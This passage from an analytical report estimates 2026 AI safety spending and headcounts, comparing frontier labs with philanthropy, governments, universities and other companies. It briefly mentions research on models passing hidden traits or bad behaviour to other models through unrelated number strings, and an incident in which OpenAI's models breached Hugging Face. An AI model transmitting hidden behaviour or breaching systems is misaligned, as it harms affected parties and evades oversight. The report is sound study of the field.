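Much of that $1 billion pays for lobbying, training courses, conferences and policy analysis. Tallinn's priorities for SFF, for example, include liability laws and speed limits on AI development. Astralis focuses on governance and international cooperation.

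The only large funder with a usable breakdown is Coefficient, whose technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total. That was 45% of the $351 million. Applying 45% to the whole corrected total gives

$1,002 million × 0.45 = $451 million

for technical research. The fraction is probably too high for SFF and Astralis, and too low for Schmidt Sciences, which funds academic research. It may also be too low for Coefficient in 2026, since Resolution and Redwood, two of its biggest grantees this year, are research organisations. The other 55% isn't all advocacy either. Some of Coefficient's security grants presumably pay for research that would pass a broad definition of safety.

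### Governments

The UK has the largest government programme with a published budget. AISI had £66 million in 2025/26 and is due to get £60 million a year until 2029/30, according to the spending plans of its parent department, DSIT (2025). The £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026.

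In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million but gave no yearly split. Spread evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, it would add £40 million a year, raising AISI's annual budget to £100 million, or $134 million. The same package includes £295 million for biosecurity, cyber defence and finding software vulnerabilities. Those projects use AI to defend against threats, and few, if any, study how to make AI itself safe.

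The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, does research in-house and has more than £15 million to give out in grants. All of its budget counts as research spending here, although part of it pays for advising ministers. McAleese counted 50 technical FTEs there, which works out at $1.6 million of budget each, so AISI must have many more staff than he listed or spend a lot on grants and computing.

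AISI's grant programmes can also cause double counting. The Alignment Project, its fund for outside researchers, had more than £27 million for some 60 projects, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences also contributed. Adding the whole £27 million to AISI's budget would count their money twice and treat OpenAI's as government spending.

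The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also funds AI safety, but DSIT reports only the agency's total budget, £184 million for 2025/26 and £220 million for 2026/27. If 5% of the 2026/27 budget goes to AI safety, that is £11 million, or about $15 million.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, has only $11 million in 2026 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The administration asked for $28 million for 2027, partly to study Chinese models and promote the use of American AI abroad. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and the House's draft budget for 2027 would cut the laboratory funding of CAISI's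 parent agency by 14%.

Spending by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, is harder to estimate. The NSF announced $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. The NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, now run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Ten awards would cost about $15 million. The calculation below includes this money in university research to avoid counting it twice.

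McAleese counts 50 FTEs at the European AI Office. At $200,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year, hardly any of it for research. Adding AISI ($80 million), ARIA ($15 million) and CAISI ($11 million) brings the government total to $116 million, or $106 million without the AI Office.

### Universities

McAleese's estimates of academic spending in 2023 ran from $220,000 to $64 million a year. Almost all of the difference comes from who is counted. The low figure covers only academics connected with effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind many of the field's early funders. The high figure adds everyone else at universities whose work contributes to AI safety.

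His best guess was about $1 million, close to the bottom of the range, plus $10 million a year from the NSF programme. He reasoned that Open Philanthropy and similar funders already paid for most of the academic groups he knew of, such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Adding the full cost of those groups to the foundations' grants would count the same money twice.

Gavin Leech argued that academia's contribution is much larger. He started from the huge amount of research universities do on subjects related to safety, such as making models transparent, robust or safe to train by trial and error. Little of this research is aimed at very advanced AI, so each dollar of it should count for only a small fraction of a dollar of dedicated safety research, but there is so much of it that the total can still be large. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* summarises his result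 as academia contributing roughly as much as effective altruism.

The argument is sound, but the answer is very sensitive to its inputs. The NSF spends about $1 billion a year on computer science. Suppose 10% of that goes to related subjects, and each dollar is worth 10 cents of dedicated safety research:

$1 billion × 0.1 × 0.1 = $10 million

The result is $90 million if both fractions are 30% and $0.9 million if both are 3%. All of these fractions are defensible, and the results range about as widely as McAleese's.

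A spending share also shouldn't discount outside spending unless it discounts the labs' spending in the same way. An estimator who discounts a university's robustness research because it does little about severe risks should also discount a lab's work on human feedback to the extent that it mainly makes a chatbot more helpful.

The conference papers allow a rough check. Of the safety papers from 2026, 804 had no confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. If each took one person six months to a year, at $100,000 a year, together they cost about $40 million to $80 million. Including papers from NeurIPS and other venues would raise the figure, while excluding those by companies or with little connection to severe risks would lower it.

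That puts the cost at about $60 million, close to McAleese's upper limit and far above his best guess. His estimate was for 2023, when the three conferences had about a tenth as many safety papers as they do now. The paper count also uses a loose definition of safety, so $60 million is more likely to be too high than too low for safety research narrowly defined. Spending on all robustness and explainability research worldwide could easily reach several hundred million dollars.

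### The outside total

The total should also include the roughly 70 technical staff McAleese counts at companies that aren't frontier labs, such as Goodfire. These companies get their money largely from investors and customers, so lists of grants miss most of it. At $500,000 each, the staff cost about $35 million a year.

| Source of money | All AI safety work | Research only |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $1,002 million | $451 million |
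| Governments | $116 million | $106 million |
| Universities' other funding | $60 million | $60 million |
| Companies that aren't frontier labs | $35 million | $35 million |
| Total | $1,213 million | $652 million |

It is worth comparing the $652 million with the number of people it is supposed to support. At McAleese's growth rate, his 514 technical FTEs outside the labs would have become about 620 by September 2026. Leaving out the $60 million for academics who weren't on his list, the outside groups would be spending

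$592 million / 620 = $950,000 per person

That seems like a lot for nonprofits and universities. At $500,000 each, the 620 people would cost only $310 million. Perhaps McAleese missed many people, or outside groups have started spending heavily on compute. Coefficient has been encouraging its grantees to ask for bigger compute budgets and higher salaries. But the most likely explanation for much of the gap is that a good part of the money hasn't been spent yet. If so, $652 million is too high, even after spreading Coefficient's grants over two years.

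### The labs' share of spending

A middle estimate of the labs' spending on safety staff is $200 million, for about 200 people at $1 million each. Their safety compute comes to about $2.2 billion. Anthropic accounts for $1.2 billion of that, based on its disclosed 6% of R&D compute, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for about $500 million each, based on an assumed 2%. These figures can be compared with the outside total in at least three ways.

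| What is compared | Labs | Outside | Labs' share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff against all outside spending | $200 million | $1,213 million | 14% | 8–25% |
| Lab staff and compute against all outside spending | $2,400 million | $1,213 million | 66% | 58–74% |
| Lab staff and compute against outside research | $2,400 million | $652 million | 79% | 72–84% |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about the labs' staff costs ($100 million to $400 million) and compute costs ($1.6 billion to $3.1 billion), but not about the outside totals, which are held fixed.

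The 14% leaves out the labs' spending on computing but includes outside groups' spending on computing, conferences and campaigns. Counting only lab staff and outside research gives 200 / 852, or 23%, which is about what one would expect from the headcount. The 23% still includes outside groups' computing, so the labs' share of salaries alone would be somewhat higher.

Adding lab compute raises the labs' share to 66%. This figure still favours the outsiders, because the $1,213 million for outside spending includes advocacy, policy work and training, while the $2,400 million for the labs excludes spending on their policy teams. Using Manifund's uncorrected total for philanthropy, which takes announced grants at face value, would lower the labs' share to 54%.

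The 79% is the closest to a like-for-like comparison because it compares the labs' research with everyone else's. Even so, Anthropic's 6% may cover a broader range of work than Coefficient's technical team funds. The spending figures also cover different periods, because Anthropic's $1.2 billion is an annualised third-quarter figure. With $268 million of safety compute in the first half, $300 million in the third quarter and the same again in the fourth, the total for 2026 is about $870 million. Using that total lowers the 79% to 76% and the 66% to 63%.

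The next table changes one assumption at a time in the 79% estimate.

| Assumption | Low value | Labs' share | High value | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of R&D compute at all three labs | 1% | 58% | 10% | 92% |
| University research not paid for by foundations | $1 million | 80% | $500 million | 69% |
| Research as a share of philanthropic spending | 30% | 83% | 70% | 73% |
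| What Coefficient's grantees spend in 2026 | $506 million | 81% | $1,000 million | 75% |
| Cost of lab staff | $100 million | 78% | $400 million | 80% |

The result depends most on the share of the labs' R&D compute that goes to safety, and changes by 34 percentage points between the low and high values for that share. McAleese's range for university spending, from $220,000 to $64 million, would change the result by less than two points. Quadrupling the cost of lab staff also adds only two points, so better information about salaries or team sizes would hardly improve the estimate.

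Smaller omissions change the labs' share even less. In October, Nvidia committed compute valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Counting this as $50 million a year of outside research lowers the labs' share from 79% to 77%.

Whether to count lab compute makes a larger difference. Without it, the share falls from 79% to 23%. Leaving it out may make sense when measuring effort, but not when measuring spending.

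The exact percentage depends heavily on guesses about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but whether the labs account for a majority does not. Even if neither company used any compute for safety, Anthropic's $1.2 billion in safety compute and the three labs' spending on staff would make up 68% of research spending. In that case, the labs' share would fall below half only if Anthropic's safety compute cost less than $452 million a year. That is 2.3% of its R&D compute, well under half the share it disclosed for one week in July.

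## Lab money outside labs and outside money inside them

The labs' 79% share of research spending measures the work that labs perform. To find the share they pay for, an estimator has to sort the research into four cells:

| | A lab pays | Someone else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a lab | A: an OpenAI employee tests a model for deception | B: a nonprofit's evaluator tests it at OpenAI's office, on a foundation's grant |
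| Outside labs | C: a doctoral student studies deception on an OpenAI grant | D: Redwood Research studies it on a Coefficient Giving grant |

Labs perform (A + B) / (A + B + C + D) of the research and pay for (A + C) / (A + B + C + D). The gap between the two shares is therefore

(C − B) / (A + B + C + D)

With total research spending of about $3.1 billion, C has to exceed B by $31 million to open a gap of one percentage point.

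Research counts here as inside a lab if the lab's employees do it, or if visitors do it on the lab's premises and internal systems. A lab researcher who mentors a student or co-writes a university's paper therefore still counts in cell A. Such help is common. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the conference papers on safety but led only 42 of them. If 200 lab researchers costing $1 million each spend 5% of their time this way, outsiders get $10 million worth of help a year.

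### Grants and fellowships

The labs' best-known joint grant programme is the $10 million AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. That is a small sum, enough to employ about three lab researchers for three years. Some of it came from philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

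The fund pays only for research on models that companies have already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, so it can't help outsiders study a model before release. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the labs' own industry body, has managed the fund since.

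OpenAI announced another $10 million in December 2023 for a program called Superalignment Fast Grants. The money was for universities, graduate students, nonprofits and individuals, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. One topic was weak-to-strong generalisation, which means using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, AISI's fund for outside researchers, Business Today (2026) reported. This is the £5.6 million that this report has already subtracted from the UK government's spending. OpenAI said the fund already had many expert-reviewed proposals, so the money may reach researchers fairly quickly.

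OpenAI also launched a Safety Fellowship for outsiders in April. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) compares it with programmes at other companies. Google places students and fellows on its own research teams for several months, which puts their work in cell A. Microsoft and Meta give grants to academics, which belong in cell C if the two companies count as labs.

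Anthropic's fellowship is probably the largest of these flows, and its terms allow a rough cost per person. Anthropic pays each fellow $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for compute. Over a four-month stay of 17 weeks, that comes to

17 × $3,850 + 4 × $15,000 = $125,000

The fellows work in a shared space with mentors from Anthropic, but they mostly use openly published models and services that anyone can buy, so their work belongs in C. In one project, they studied how a model that "loves owls" can pass that preference to another model through strings of numbers unrelated to owls. Anthropic reports that bad behaviour can spread in the same way.

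The number of fellows is the least certain part of any total. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* lists planned cohorts for May, July and autumn 2026, and five research tracks, only one of which is called AI safety. If 40 people in each cohort worked on safety, the year's cost would be 120 × $125,000 = $15 million.

Fellows make more difference to a headcount. Those 120 people would amount to 40 FTEs. With the middle estimate of 163 lab researchers, and 514 people outside the labs, the labs' share of the field is 28% if the fellows are counted as lab researchers and 23% if they are counted as outsiders.

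Some much larger pledges don't pay for research on making AI safe. OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to AI tools, training and technical help for defending essential services against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). That is about 20 times a reasonable estimate for everything else in cell C. Counting it all as one year's outside safety research would lower the labs' share of the work to 58% and raise the share they pay for to 83%. OpenAI's $2 million pledge for research on AI and children, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), does fund research, but it would count as safety research only under a very broad definition.

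### Free access and outside evaluators

Labs also support outside research by giving free access to their models. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units in which labs sell this access. A spending share should count these tokens at their cost to the lab, not their sale price, because the other compute in the calculation is also valued at what the lab pays. At 27 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, the figure assumed for Anthropic in 2026, tokens that would sell for $1 million cost the lab $270,000 to provide.

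Payments to evaluators are harder to trace, because some evaluators refuse them. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would study its models from inside the company. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no money from OpenAI for its six-week pilot. OpenAI provides the compute, equipment and desks. Transluce's salaries therefore belong in cell B and the compute in cell A.

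Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is two person-years, or $1 million at $500,000 per person-year. METR plans to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. If outsiders pay for the staff of all three groups, and the METR and Transluce teams each cost about as much as Apollo's, cell B contains about $3 million.

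Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. If OpenAI pays for the work, it belongs in cell A. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which would have moved all of Goodfire's safety research into that cell.

An evaluator that takes outside funding instead of a lab's money still isn't fully independent, because the lab largely decides what it sees. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether they get any further access. It can request redactions of confidential information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models used only inside OpenAI. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.

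Other outside support for work inside labs is rare or small. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years. A government could give a lab free time on a public supercomputer, but $10 million worth would add less than half a percent to the three labs' estimated $2.2 billion of safety compute. AISI's tests of unreleased models are a borderline case, but moving a tenth of its $80 million budget from D to B would change the share that labs perform by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

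### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest funder to classify because it is a nonprofit whose wealth is almost entirely a stake in OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

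The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. Of that, $40.5 million went to 208 community groups, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. This explains why Manifund lists no safety grants from the foundation for that year.

Giving has grown enormously since then. By early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). These figures cover all causes, and much of the traceable money is unrelated to safety. In April the foundation announced $100 million for life sciences. It has also promised more than $125 million for health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 local nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

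The OpenAI Foundation funds safety research under a programme called AI Resilience. In the spring, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants under the programme. But the programme has four parts: biosecurity, cyberdefence, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of the models themselves. Only the last, which includes alignment research and independent institutions to evaluate models, clearly fits the narrow definition. In late September the foundation was still linking to Zaremba's post as the programme's latest news.

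The amount paid for safety research so far is unknown. Manifund's expected $250 million for 2026 seems to build on the same $130 million, and if so, it probably also includes biosecurity and cyberdefence. If model safety gets a quarter of the $250 million and grantees spend it over two years, the foundation is paying for about $30 million of safety research in 2026.

That research happens outside OpenAI, so it belongs in the outside row, but the right column is less obvious. The grants could count as philanthropy because they don't come out of OpenAI's revenue or its research teams' budget. Coefficient Giving's money similarly comes largely from Facebook, through its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and hardly anyone calls it Meta's money. But Moskovitz doesn't control Meta. The foundation controls OpenAI, and its board may be reluctant to fund research likely to embarrass the lab. It is therefore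 more natural to treat the foundation's grants as lab money, at least until it has substantial assets besides OpenAI shares.

Even so, a slump would affect the grants differently from a lab's own research budget. A billion dollars a year is 0.6% of the foundation's $167 billion in assets, and would still be only 6% if OpenAI lost 90% of its value. A fall in the share price would probably matter less to the grants than being unable to sell the shares.

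Gifts from lab employees and founders count as outside money in the figures below, because the company has already paid these people and they choose where the money goes. When a company matches an employee's gift, as Anthropic does, the match is lab money. Counting founders' gifts as lab money would oddly require anyone who treats Meta as a lab to reclassify most of Coefficient's grants. METR applies a stricter rule to its own funding and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Anyone measuring dependence on the industry might prefer METR's rule, because such gifts rise and fall with the value of the labs. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties a possible $40 billion a year of future giving to two share listings.

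### The share by who pays

The next table estimates cell C for 2026. The Superalignment Fast Grants are left at zero, on the assumption that researchers have spent them.

| Lab money for outside research | Basis | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | $10 million over three years | $3 million |
| The Alignment Project | $7.5 million over two years | $4 million |
| Anthropic fellows | 120 people at $125,000 | $15 million |
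| Other fellowships and university grants | Guess | $10 million |
| Free model access, at cost | Guess | $5 million |
| Paid work by outside evaluators | Guess | $10 million |
| Total | | $47 million |

More than half of the total is a guess, and the number of fellows is an assumption. It also leaves out matched donations, which could be substantial. Rounding it to $50 million and adding the other estimates gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

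| | Labs pay | OpenAI Foundation pays | Others pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside labs | 2,400 | 0 | 3 | 2,403 |
| Outside labs | 50 | 30 | 649 | 729 |
| Total | 2,450 | 30 | 652 | 3,132 |

The labs perform 77% of this research, slightly less than the earlier 79% because the outside total now includes grants from labs and the foundation. They pay for 78%, or 79% if the foundation's money counts as theirs. Doubling the $50 million would raise the 78% by less than half a percentage point, so the guesses in cell C have little effect on the result.

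They matter much more when lab compute is excluded, since it accounts for $2.2 billion of the $2.4 billion in cell A. The table below also shows what happens if the foundation spends the full $250 million on safety research in one year.

| Lab compute | Foundation's safety research | Performed by labs | Paid for by labs | Paid for by labs and foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | $30 million | 77% | 78% | 79% |
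| Included | $250 million | 72% | 73% | 81% |
| Left out | $30 million | 22% | 27% | 30% |
| Left out | $250 million | 18% | 22% | 43% |

In the last row, the labs perform less than a fifth of the research, but labs and the foundation together pay for more than two fifths of it. Foundation spending of $250 million a year is too high for 2026 but plausible later. Zaremba says the foundation plans to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and life sciences in the longer term, and a tenth of that, spread over ten years, would be $250 million a year.

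## How the share changed after 2022

Two estimates made years apart show a trend only if they cover the same kinds of organisation, define safety research the same way and count by the same method. McAleese gave OpenAI 20 technical safety researchers in 2022, while Olson's column gave it roughly 200 in March 2026, according to Mentat. These figures don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew tenfold, because McAleese and Olson counted different jobs. Olson's column also covers only one date, so it can't show a trend on its own.

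The list of organisations can change between years even when the estimates cover the same kinds of organisation. A nonprofit that opened in 2024 belongs in the 2025 total and counts as zero in 2022. A university group that already existed in 2022 belongs in both totals, even if the estimator only noticed it later.

### Why the 2025 series can't show a trend

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* charts the field back to 2010, but it uses each organisation's present size for every past year. The labs' share in this series can therefore change only when an organisation opens or closes.

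The series lists 85 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in both 2022 and 2025. The total rises from 386 to 604, so the three labs' share falls from 22% to 14%. Because the series does not update the labs' figure, the fall does not show whether their teams grew or shrank.

The estimates for earlier years are less reliable. For 2015, the series has 56 people in the field, 30 of them (54%) at Google DeepMind. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. His earlier method, which assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from one person, would put the three labs' share in 2022 at 29% instead of 22%, but neither figure is based on data from that year.

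### Headcounts in 2022 and 2025

Luckily McAleese also counted the field at the time. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put it at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, with a range for each organisation. The technical table adds up to 277, of whom 55 were at the labs:

| Lab | 2022 | 95% range for 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
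| Google DeepMind (DeepMind in 2022) | 20 | 5–60 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | | 85 |

That makes the share of the same three labs 20% in 2022 and 14% in 2025. Meta has no entry for 2022, so its five FTEs count as outside the labs in the 2025 figure. The two tables also cover slightly different fields.

The biggest difference between the 2022 and 2025 counts is the 2022 "Other" row, which covers about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees and has no equivalent in 2025. The row began as 50 authors from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Commenters objected that many of them worked at organisations already in the table, so McAleese checked six months of authors by hand and kept only those who didn't.

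The 2025 table lists 20 organisations that existed by 2022 but had no technical row of their own then. They include MATS, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and several university groups, and together they have 143 FTEs. McAleese probably counted some of their people under "Other" in 2022 and must have missed the rest.

There are at least two fair ways to deal with this. One is to drop "Other" from 2022 and the 20 late additions from 2025, leaving the organisations listed in 2022 plus those that opened later. Another is to drop "Other" but add the 20 organisations to 2022, assuming, without better information, that they were half their 2025 size.

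| How the field is counted | Labs' share in 2022 | Labs' share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Both tables as published | 55 / 277 = 20% | 85 / 604 = 14% |
| Late additions left out of 2025 | 55 / 197 = 28% | 85 / 461 = 18% |
| Late additions put into 2022 at half size | 55 / 269 = 20% | 85 / 604 = 14% |
| Only organisations active and listed in both years | 55 / 167 = 33% | 85 / 223 = 38% |

The last row doesn't follow the rule about new organisations, and it is the only one in which the labs' share rises. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, grew from 4 to 30 people. The other 13 outside organisations in that row had 108 people in total in both 2022 and 2025, though some grew and some shrank. The labs grew by more than half over the same period. Nearly all the growth outside the labs therefore came from organisations that were new or that McAleese had not counted before.

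His entries, compared fairly, suggest that the labs' share fell by six to ten percentage points. A small error could reverse that result. The labs would have needed about 129 researchers in 2025 to keep their 20% share, 44 more than he listed.

McAleese could easily have missed that many. In 2022 he counted the different people named on DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety publications, a method that can count an occasional co-author as a full-time researcher. In 2025 he guessed the numbers from each lab's research agenda and output. OpenAI's fall from 20 to 15 may be partly due to this change in method.

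Google DeepMind's own figures show that its teams had 30 to 50 people in 2024, after growing by 39% in 2023 and 37% in 2024. This implies 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022, so McAleese's estimate of 20 was about right. At the same rate of growth, the teams would have had 41 to 69 people by mid-2025, but he listed 30. An undercount there could account for up to 39 of the missing 44 people, and Anthropic, the lab he was least certain about in 2022, could account for the rest.

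The re-estimated lab teams for 2026 also show no clear change from 2022. With 112 to 204 people at the three labs and about 620 outside them, the labs' share is 15% to 25%, a range centered on the 2022 share of 20%.

Other 2022 estimates of the field's size would give a different baseline. Two posts put the technical field at 100 to 200 people and at about 150, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, got 100 by assuming ten groups of ten. Dividing McAleese's count of 55 people at the labs by those totals gives the labs a share of 28% to 55%. But anyone who counts only 100 people in the field is using a stricter definition than McAleese, and would presumably count fewer than 55 at the labs too.

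The labs' recorded share of non-technical staff fell from 23% in 2022 (20 of 86) to 4% in 2025 (20 of 489), a drop that is hard to believe. Both tables list exactly ten people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, so the whole change comes from a longer list of organizations outside the labs. Some of the added organizations had existed for years, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, with 48 FTEs between them. McAleese may have reused the 2022 lab figures in 2025.

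### Teams and departures at the labs

Anthropic accounts for most of the growth in the labs' row. It had 164 employees when McAleese estimated its costs in 2023, and he guessed that 10 to 40 of them, or 6% to 24% of the company, did safety research. No other frontier lab came close to that proportion. As Anthropic grew into a large business, its safety team could get much bigger while becoming a smaller part of the company, but only the team's size affects the labs' share of the field.

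OpenAI has attracted far more attention, mostly for closing teams. Its safety headcount, narrowly defined, seems to have risen and then fallen. McAleese's figure for 2022 was 20. Kokotajlo remembered a later total of about 30 and thought 16 remained by August 2024, after the superalignment team had closed. Losing 14 people would lower the labs' share of the field by about one and a half percentage points, if nobody outside hired them.

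Later reorganisations affected the count less than the headlines suggest. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite its name, the team didn't do alignment research. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI set it up in September 2024 to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, and to help keep internal operations consistent with that mission. Anyone who counted those seven as safety researchers would have inflated a team of 16 to 30 by between a quarter and a half, and would then have wrongly reported a loss of safety researchers when the team was disbanded.

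The Preparedness team matters more, because assessing catastrophic risks from models is safety research under any definition. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says these senior staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

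If the same people are doing the same work, the labs' share hasn't changed. But the reorganisation makes OpenAI's safety researchers harder to count. An outsider could look for members of a Preparedness team, but not for people who assess biological risk within a larger group that has other duties. Constantin also pointed out that no single team now has an overview of the risks. That could affect the quality of the work without changing any measure of its quantity.

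By August OpenAI had also recently lost its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke; its ethics lead; and its chief futurist, Josh Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, according to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese report on the Financial Times story. The head of Preparedness, who had come from Anthropic in February, moved to studying AI that improves itself. The press covers these changes because the people are well known, but it rarely reports the hiring of a junior researcher, so a tally of news stories will nearly always make a lab's safety staff seem to be shrinking.

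OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni said he believed they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job.

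The three people who left make up 10% to 19% of the narrow estimate for OpenAI, but their departure lowers the labs' share of the whole field by only about a third of a percentage point. The researchers feared that colleagues would also become less willing to raise safety concerns. That wouldn't show up in a headcount, at least until people started to resign.

### New organisations outside

Organisations outside the labs that have opened since the start of 2023 had 233 technical FTEs in the 2025 table. That is nearly four times the combined total of the 30 FTEs the labs are listed as adding and the 30 in Google DeepMind's entire 2025 team.

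 The comparison with the labs' 30 extra researchers alone is starker still, at nearly eight to one.

AISI is the largest of them. In April 2023, the UK government announced £100 million for what became the institute, and two years later McAleese counted 50 technical staff there. Without those 50, the three labs' share in 2025 would be 15% instead of 14%. METR had 31 people, Goodfire 29, Apollo Research 19 and Transluce 15.

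A few older groups closed over the same period. The 2025 table lists the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, MIRI's technical research and Sam Bowman's group at New York University as ending in 2024. Together they had 28 people in 2022, so the closures offset only a small part of the growth.

### Moves between labs, universities and nonprofits

When a researcher moves from a university to a lab, the labs' share rises more than when a lab hires someone new to the field, because the move also reduces the number of researchers outside the labs. With 163 people at the labs and about 620 outside, each move raises the labs' share by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for a new recruit. Fifty moves would raise it by more than six points.

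When researchers move between frontier labs, the labs' combined share doesn't change. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, criticising OpenAI for favouring "shiny products" over safety (Fortune, 2025). His move was a serious loss for OpenAI but left the labs' total unchanged.

Nobody seems to have published a count of safety researchers moving between sectors. For AI in general, *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites studies showing a sharp rise since 2022 in university researchers leaving for industry. It also mentions a reported offer by Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher, or $62.5 million a year, which is enough to employ 125 people at a nonprofit at $500,000 each. Such offers go to people who can make models more capable, so they are a poor guide to what happens to a typical safety researcher.

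Training programmes have the best data on where people in safety end up working. MATS had trained 446 fellows in about four years, and says that around 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded start-ups. If those rates hold for all 446, about 360 work in the field and 45 have co-founded a start-up. Three of the organisations they co-founded, Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex, had 29 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 table. But MATS doesn't say how many alumni went to labs. If a quarter of the 360 did, they would be more than half of the 163 lab researchers.

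A separate analysis of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, a third of whom were from MATS, comes closer to measuring the labs' share by headcount. Its author made a quick estimate that about 30 of the alumni, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The estimate leaves out alumni on the labs' safety teams, who would have to be counted to calculate that share.

Without better data on moves, the two headcounts are the main evidence. Among researchers who work on severe risks, the labs' share was about 20% in 2022 and is probably between 15% and 25% now, so it may have risen or fallen. If the field includes every university researcher with a safety paper, a fall is more likely. The three big machine learning conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022, and two of them accepted 999 in 2026. Only 16% of the 2026 papers with retrievable text had a link to any known safety organisation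 or funder, including the labs.

### Spending in 2023 and 2026

There is no comparable breakdown of spending for 2022, so a comparison has to start a year later. These are the figures for 2023 in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*:

| Source of money | 2023 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million |
| Academia and the National Science Foundation | $11 million |
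| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million |
| Individual donors | $2 million |
| Four companies | $32 million |
| Total | $125 million |

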